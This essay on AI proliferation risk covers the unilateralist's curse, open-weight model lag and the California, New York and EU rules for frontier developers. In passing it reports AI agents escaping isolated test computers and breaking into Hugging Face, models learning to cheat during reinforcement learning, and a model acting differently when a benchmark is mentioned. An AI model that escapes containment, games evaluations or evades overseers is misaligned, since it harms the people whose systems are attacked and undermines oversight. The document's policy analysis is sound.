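Shared evidence can make it much less likely that any builder dismisses the risk, even if each builder's average chance of doing so stays at 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that some early event convinces nearly everyone, which leaves each builder with a 1% chance of dismissing the risk. Otherwise the evidence stays ambiguous and each builder has a 21% chance. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 20 builders dismisses the risk is 34%, compared with 64% if their judgments were independent. If all 20 always reached the same conclusion, it would be 5%.

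The drawback is that skeptics then come in groups. On average, one of the 20 builders is a skeptic in all these cases, but if the evidence stays ambiguous, about four dismiss the risk at the same time. Regulators and other companies would find four careless builders much harder to deal with than one.

Shared tools can make builders safer without changing what they believe. Suppose 5% of builders dismiss the risk, but a standard toolkit comes with good safety methods switched on, and four out of five skeptics leave them on because removing them is too much trouble. Only 1% of builders would then be both dismissive and unprotected, and a group of 20 would have an 18% chance of including at least one. But a flaw in the toolkit would affect everyone who relied on it. If there is a 10% chance that its methods fail on very capable systems, the chance that at least one of the 20 is unprotected rises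 to about 26%, and wider use of the toolkit cannot bring it below 10%.

### Why the builders who go ahead are unusually optimistic

The builders who go ahead with a dangerous project tend to be more optimistic about it than others who could build it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Each of them estimates the step's net benefit. If they all act on their own estimates, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and that person's estimate is likely to be too high.

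One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of the step plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the step is harmful, with a true value of −1, each person has about a 16% chance of judging it to be good. If people judge and act independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50% in a group of four and 97% in a group of 20. Nobody in the model is selfish, and people underestimate the value as often as they overestimate it.

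A survey of everyone able to build dangerous AI would therefore understate how common dismissal is among those who build it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of the organizations able to build it dismiss the risk. If 90% of those organizations build it and only 10% of the others do, then 32% of the organizations that build it dismiss the risk.

The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect every group, because people who know they may be wrong act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues accept that rational people could correct for the curse. In one version of their model, a person in a group of two should act only if they estimate the action's value at above 0.54, and in a group of four only if they estimate it at above 1. But a builder who corrects this way has to treat other companies' restraint as evidence of danger, and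 a skeptic may instead see it as timidity or a chance to get ahead.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support discouraging them. This is a reasonable objection to a general rule against acting alone, since many useful inventions began with someone who ignored the majority. The objection is weaker for AI if a mistake could lead to a permanent loss of control.

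The curse can also undermine a joint slowdown. If an agreement takes effect only when every builder joins, the builder with the lowest opinion of the agreement decides whether it happens.

### How much time later builders have to learn

Later builders can learn from earlier ones only if enough time passes between them. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models is a rough estimate of that time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. By this measure, on December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

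The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

Some of the variation comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from May 2026, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they can see, so the private figure may be more accurate.

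All of these gaps are shorter than the two years Yudkowsky guessed, though his guess concerned much more dangerous abilities and five followers instead of one.

Three months is not long to learn from an accident. The detailed investigations of the break-in at Hugging Face came out about six weeks after it happened. That leaves about seven weeks of a 93-day gap to design a repair, test it and persuade other builders to use it.

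Most later builders will have more than 93 days, because that figure applies to the fastest follower. The twentieth builder will arrive later, with more incidents to study. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Those models can cause instructive accidents before any public model is as capable, as most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in did.

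But a person who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to build anything and, as AISI warns, can remove its safeguards. Once such models are powerful enough to be dangerous, each release will immediately let many more people run one carelessly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an August 2025 finding that models that run on consumer hardware match the performance of the leading models within a year.

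### What would make dismissal rarer

Clear incidents should help persuade later builders to take the risk seriously, although the best-known skeptics kept their views after the break-in of July 2026. Incidents that cause trouble for many people may be more persuasive. In response to researchers' disclosure of a wave of critical software vulnerabilities in October 2026, Lambert (2026) publicly questioned his earlier position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* But he was writing about hacking, a danger much easier to observe than misalignment.

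Cheap, ready-made safety methods could change a skeptic's behavior even if the skeptic's beliefs stayed the same. In the first section's illustrative model, a builder who puts the risk at 0.1% spends nothing on safety. If shared methods cut the cost of safety effort by three-quarters, the same builder would spend about $35 million and unknowingly reduce the true risk from 10% to 5%.

Professional norms don't require agreement either. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) suggests the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". People who follow such a norm keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group, or to an institution that represents it. For example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information after the publication of two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological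 weapons. Biologists who submitted papers to those journals had to go through the screening even if they thought the worry was exaggerated.

AI developers do not yet share a norm of this kind. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI measured the model's ability to write working attacks on software and reduced it before releasing the parameters. In contrast, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Zhipu had released a model with strong hacking abilities "without meaningful safeguards", about five months after Anthropic announced the first model with such abilities. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models. Both cases are about misuse, so they are only indirect evidence of how the two companies would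 handle misalignment.

### What would keep dismissal alive

If the first very powerful AI behaves well, later builders may take this as proof that alignment is easy. They could be wrong. Some faults may stay hidden until a system is more capable, and others, according to *AGI Ruin*, may return after a first repair seems to have removed them. Even if the first system is safe, other companies may see only that nothing went wrong, and not how much work that took.

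Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human preferences, shares part of this concern in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), although he is much more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He expects that companies will be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary business experience won't force them to solve it until it is too late. He also doubts that experts will agree strongly about the danger before AI systems pose a meaningful risk of extinction each year.

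But he thinks developers can learn more in advance than Yudkowsky claims, because they can create small examples of deceptive behavior in the laboratory and study them. His view implies that later builders will have useful evidence, though nothing will force them to look at it.

New entrants can also dismiss the risk because they have not lived through earlier failures. Stockton Rush entered the submersible industry, which had a strong safety record, and rejected the certification that had probably contributed to it. A new AI company could make the same mistake by rejecting safety work that it regards as an older company's bureaucracy.

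Group loyalty can also keep people from learning, since they can easily dismiss a foreign rival's warning as self-interested. A Chinese company that distrusted Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown would have less reason to suspect self-interest if Andrew Yao at Tsinghua gave the same warning.

### Inherited safety and help from aligned AI

Some critics of the proliferation argument accept that careless builders will exist but doubt that one of them could still cause a catastrophe. Christiano rejects the idea that safety requires a single pivotal act. He thinks aligned AI could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating that misaligned AI is dangerous, and using up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Poorly protected computers are a plausible example. If aligned AI has already secured them, a misaligned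 system has fewer places to spread.

Better safety research could protect even later builders who see no need for it, if they copy the leaders' methods. They are most likely to copy methods that also improve the product. Training on human preferences became standard because it makes models more useful, whatever a developer believes about extinction. Other protections seem to spread less well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes later builders who copied the leading models' abilities faster than their safeguards.

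There is some evidence that a careful leader can help defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted organizations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. But users remain exposed until they receive the fixes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web considers this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

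In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) accepts most of the proliferation argument, agreeing that if the world lets other AGI projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system eventually. But he denies that the first careful developer should stop the others by force. It could instead show its surprising new abilities to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders could then help regulate everyone. He warns that a company known to be planning a forcible shutdown of its competitors would frighten them into taking more risks. Some builders would then be careless even though they did not dismiss the danger.

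Critch's later essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes that many people and institutions could bring about the change through many smaller acts. According to one commenter's paraphrase, Yudkowsky replied that Critch's own example, an "AI immune system", would also require politically unacceptable steps.

A commenter on Critch's first essay pointed out that people who favor a pivotal act usually imagine a world where most organizations are not worried about AI, and that calling the problem a job for the United Nations does no good in that world. Critch's plan can still work if AI companies dismiss the risk, but only if governments do not. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on superintelligence, which suggests that governments can at least be persuaded to discuss the danger.

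Another commenter suggested that a safe AI could protect people without stopping other projects by developing vaccines against engineered viruses, deterring attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that tried one, and helping rivals reach compromises. The commenter later saw a major weakness in this idea, because a cautious project spends time and money on safety and may fall behind less cautious ones. A lead of three to seven months would not cover a long delay.

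The more builders there are, the more effective these protections need to be. Suppose there are 20 builders, each with a 5% chance of dismissing the risk. If every skeptic causes a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 64%. If inherited methods and outside defenses give each skeptic an independent 90% chance of being stopped, it falls to just under 10%. If they work only half the time, it is about 40%.

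Yudkowsky expects the protections to fail almost completely, because he thinks the first dangerous system could overpower everyone before they could respond. Christiano expects AI to improve more gradually. He argues that by the time any system could overpower humanity with advanced technology, slightly weaker systems will have either caused disasters in more ordinary ways or greatly advanced human research. If he is right, a builder who still dismisses the risk then will face much stronger defenses than exist today, provided the earlier systems were aligned well enough for people to trust them with that research.

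## Rules that apply whatever a developer believes

A developer who puts the risk of misalignment at zero has no reason to pay for protection against it, but may still pay to avoid a fine. A law adds a second expected loss to the first section's illustrative model. This loss is d·F, where *F* is the fine and *d* is the chance that a regulator catches and punishes a violation. A skeptic can estimate *d* as well as anyone, because it depends on the regulator. The skeptic will do the required testing if it costs less than d·F.

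Safety rules work regardless of what a developer believes only if someone else decides how much testing is enough. California, New York and the European Union all have rules on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, but all three leave much of that decision to the developer.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

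Those developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they reduce the danger and how they use outside assessors. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of models they use internally, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control, so the law covers misalignment.

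No official has to approve the framework or repeat the tests. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments reduced the number of people eligible for whistleblower protection. The final text protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents, which may or may not include the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring.

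California chose this approach deliberately. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, recommended a "trust but verify" policy. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions because the companies have much of the expertise, while public bodies check the companies' claims. But they think California still needs to strengthen these checks.

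California officials said the Hugging Face break-in, an early test of the law, did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. The developer makes that judgment first, and a leader who thinks catastrophe is impossible will never conclude that an incident has made it more likely.

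OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The law may also miss many advanced models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year had used less than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes the later stages of training, which the law also counts, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded the threshold. If so, Anthropic is a covered developer, but the law does not require it to publish risk assessments for its smaller models. A state department must recommend by January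 1, 2027 whether to change the definition.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended version she signed in March 2026 closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The largest developers must publish a framework and follow it, and all covered developers must report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

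The main difference is that New York will have a dedicated regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office within the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state every two years and pay fees that fund the office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office can also consider requiring companies to report more, so it could close a gap in the law without new legislation.

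Hochul announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. She also announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. The original bill would also have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but MultiState notes that legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

### The European code of practice

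The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that 103 to 306 models will have passed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. The Act requires developers of such models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

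The code's safety chapter is more specific than either state law. It names four risks that every signatory must assess, including loss of control. By the time a model goes on sale, the signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on its tests and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It must normally also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified.

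The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require changes. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose these fines until August 2, 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will apply them.

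OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and said the rest, particularly the part on copyright, was harmful to innovation. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

Signing the code was a poor guide to practice. Mistral signed it but came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, while Meta, which did not sign, had outside testers check its model for loss of control. The index's evidence ended in June 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone. The index also relied on public documents, and the code lets companies send most of their paperwork to the AI Office privately, so a European regulator may know more than the public does about a company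 such as Mistral. California requires public disclosure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | European code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Largely as in California | Over 10^25 operations |
| Who sets the limits on risk | The company | The company | The company, but the AI Office can object |
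| Who chooses the tests | The company | The company | The company, for four named risks |
| Who checks | Nobody routinely | A new state office | The AI Office, usually with outside evaluators |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August |

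### One skeptical developer under each set of rules

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company sincerely believes there is no chance of losing control of its models. The company has annual revenue of $2 billion and is about to release a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It would cost $20 million to test the model as carefully as a worried competitor would.

In California, the company has to publish a framework. The chief executive can set the threshold for dangerous autonomy so high that no model would reach it, choose a brief test and report that the model passed. The law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere skeptic's statements are made in good faith, but after the break-ins of 2026, a court might well doubt that they were reasonable.

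The law also penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework is legally safer than an ambitious one. This gives even developers who worry about misalignment a reason to promise less.

California's fines would not persuade the chief executive to pay for testing. If the company has a 50% chance of getting caught, its expected fine is $500,000 per violation, so it would have to expect 40 violations before $20 million of testing paid for itself. Publicity may have more effect, since customers and journalists could see how little testing the company did.

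From January, the company would be in much the same position in New York, except that the new office could ask it for more details. Those requests might expose a weak test, but they would not by themselves make the company run a better one.

EU rules come closest to making a skeptical developer test as a worried one would. The company has to test for loss of control, whatever its chief executive believes, and usually has to let outsiders take part. The maximum fine is $60 million, so even a 50% chance of getting caught makes spending $20 million on testing worthwhile. But the company still proposes how much risk is acceptable. It can also refuse to sign the code of practice, as Meta did, and argue that it meets the AI Act another way. Whether the rules work depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject a weak report.

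None of the three would have done much about the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because most of these duties begin when a model is released and OpenAI never meant to release this one. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this an "enormous blind spot" in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). She suggests running the usual pre-release tests on a company's best internal models about every three months. She also writes that no existing policy would have forced anyone to disclose the break-in. The European code may be an exception, because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale.

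### Federal proposals that would override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and both Congress and the White House have considered overriding state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against such laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) describes California as the state most affected. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but only Congress or a court can override that law.

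In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, it would require the largest developers to be audited twice a year (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The research group LawAI called it the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing the suspension of state laws and strengthening federal powers.

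A Senate proposal would go further, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of an unsafe model, although the company could challenge the decision in court. Senators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests, and that choice decides whether a skeptic's beliefs matter. Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, described the catastrophes he had in mind as biological or nuclear. A law limited to those could force a skeptic to test whether a model helps terrorists without requiring any test for loss of control.

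Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. The federal government relies instead on a June order that invites companies to submit models for voluntary testing 30 days before release. The order rules out a licensing system, but *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes something close to one in practice. The government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI released it widely on July 9 after talks about its safeguards. On the same day, agents in OpenAI's hacking test, which included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of their isolated computers.

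### Outside auditors and incident reports

An outside auditor can look for failures that a skeptical developer would not think to check for. Even Jensen Huang, who dismisses the danger of extinction, supports auditors. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations the same kind of access as its own risk assessors, and to let them report incidents (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). But a skeptical developer has little reason to offer this voluntarily.

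Auditors can also become too friendly with the companies that pay them. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the legal limit, and their plants polluted less. The result suggests that who pays the auditor matters a great deal, though the method may work less well for AI because misalignment is much harder to measure than pollution.

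Incident reporting helps because a single failure is easy to explain away. With a shared register, the hospitals that used the Therac-25 would have seen the pattern in their accidents. California must publish an anonymized summary of AI incidents every year from 2027. The main weakness is that companies report only what they notice and consider serious. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A rule could require companies to report every unauthorized access to an outside computer, whatever they think it means.

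### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. It works reasonably well for harms that even a skeptic expects, such as leaked bank details, but not for a catastrophe that the developer considers impossible. California's SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators gave up liability provisions after industry lobbying.

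Compulsory insurance could solve part of this problem by replacing the developer's estimate of the risk with an insurer's. Suppose developers must carry $1 billion of insurance, and an insurer estimates the chance of a full claim each year at 1% for a developer that tests poorly and 0.3% for one that tests well. Before the insurer's own costs, the premiums would be $10 million and $3 million a year. A developer who thinks both estimates are absurdly high will still spend $5 million on testing to save $7 million in premiums.

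The insurance has to be compulsory, because a developer who sees no risk would not buy it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a carefully designed mandate may be necessary. Insurers also need to be able to assess the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. An insurer with no data on loss of control might charge every developer the same price, which would give developers no reason to test. The insurer would also cap its payout far below the cost of the worst disasters.

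### Customers, computing providers and common tools

A large customer or a cloud company can refuse to deal with a developer that doesn't test. In the best recent example, Amazon found a way around the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's Claude Fable in June 2026. The US government then restricted exports of Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards, according to Kahn and Forlini. The outside test led to a quick repair because the government could stop sales. That case was about misuse, which is easier for outsiders to demonstrate than misalignment. Some cloud companies also have a conflict of interest because they own shares in the developers they would have to police.

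Safety methods built into common software can protect even developers who dismiss misalignment risk, but only if the methods are left on. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Box-ticking

The greatest danger with all these tools is that developers will meet the requirements without reducing the risk. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Its engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model might do something similar without anyone asking it to. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut much less often when its instructions mentioned a benchmark. A skeptical developer could run every required test on such a model and pass honestly without learning how it behaves in real use.

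Developers who worry about misalignment can also treat testing as a formality, but they have a reason to keep looking for problems after a model passes. A rule can require skeptical developers to hire testers and publish results, but it can hardly make them curious about a surprising result. Regulators could partly make up for this by letting auditors choose tests the developer has not seen and paying auditors more for finding faults.

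### The case against binding rules

Skeptics raise serious objections, some of which hold even if the risk is real. One is that rules cost small companies proportionally more. A $5 million testing program takes 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.025% at one that earns $20 billion. California exempted smaller developers from most duties for this reason. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. The exemption leaves a gap, because small companies can also be careless. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and require new legislation.

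Rules can also protect large companies from competition. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" and said the leading labs wanted rules so complicated that only they could follow them, according to Kahn and Forlini. The exemptions in SB 53 weaken this objection for now, because they leave the burden mainly on large companies. The objection is stronger against requiring every developer to have audits or insurance, which might leave only rich companies able to build advanced AI, though people who worry about proliferation might consider that an advantage.

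The most convincing objection is that legislators may require the wrong tests. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), for example, accepts that the amount of computing used in training is only a rough indicator of risk and becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If better methods cut the necessary computing by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today could be trained with less than California's threshold within a year and less than the EU's within three.

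Newer measures also have gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs pause at agreed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the proposal but notes that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI's agents became more inclined to cheat during reinforcement learning, so a limit on pretraining loss could have missed the change.

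Required safeguards can hinder defense. After the break-in, the commercial models refused to handle hostile code. If a rule had made every model refuse, Hugging Face would have had fewer ways to respond.

These objections are a reason to write rules that specify the failure to look for, such as a model evading its overseers, and leave the method open to revision. They are weaker against independent checking. If skeptics are right, a fair outside test should cost them some money but support their case.

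### Small, foreign and anonymous builders

The proliferation argument is mainly about builders who come later, and most of these tools reach them poorly.

| Tool | Small company | Foreign company | Anonymous builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Light duties or none | Only if the state can enforce a judgment against it | No |
| European rules | Yes, above the computing threshold | If it offers the model in the EU | No |
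| Liability | Weakly, since it cannot pay for a large disaster | Only where courts can reach its assets | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, if it can afford the premium | If it needs insurance to sell its model | No |
| Computing providers' conditions | If it rents its chips | If its provider takes part | Sometimes |
| Safety methods in common tools | Unless it removes them | Unless it removes them | Unless they remove them |

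Foreign companies are the easiest of the three to regulate, because many of them want to sell in Europe or the United States. But a company that gives its model away and has no office in the EU can more easily ignore a fine. Its own government would then have to act. China, for example, already requires security assessments, though they focus mostly on content.

Controlling the supply of chips is the most promising way to restrain a builder who hides. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, 10^26 operations would keep about 32,000 chips busy for 90 days. A cloud company could hardly overlook an order that large and could ask who was behind it. For 10^25 operations, the builder would need only about 3,200 chips and could spread them across several providers. backslashN worries that many proposed international agreements depend on monitoring large clusters, while on Kaplan's figures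 dangerous models may soon need much less computing power.

SB 53 would not cover a person who used little compute to remove the safeguards from somebody else's open-weight model, because it counts as a frontier developer only someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations themselves. The last company that a law can regulate in that case is the one that released the parameters. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford told Kahn and Forlini that governments are more likely to restrict open models with advanced hacking abilities than to encourage them, but that imposing restrictions would oblige governments to help defend the people who had relied on those models.
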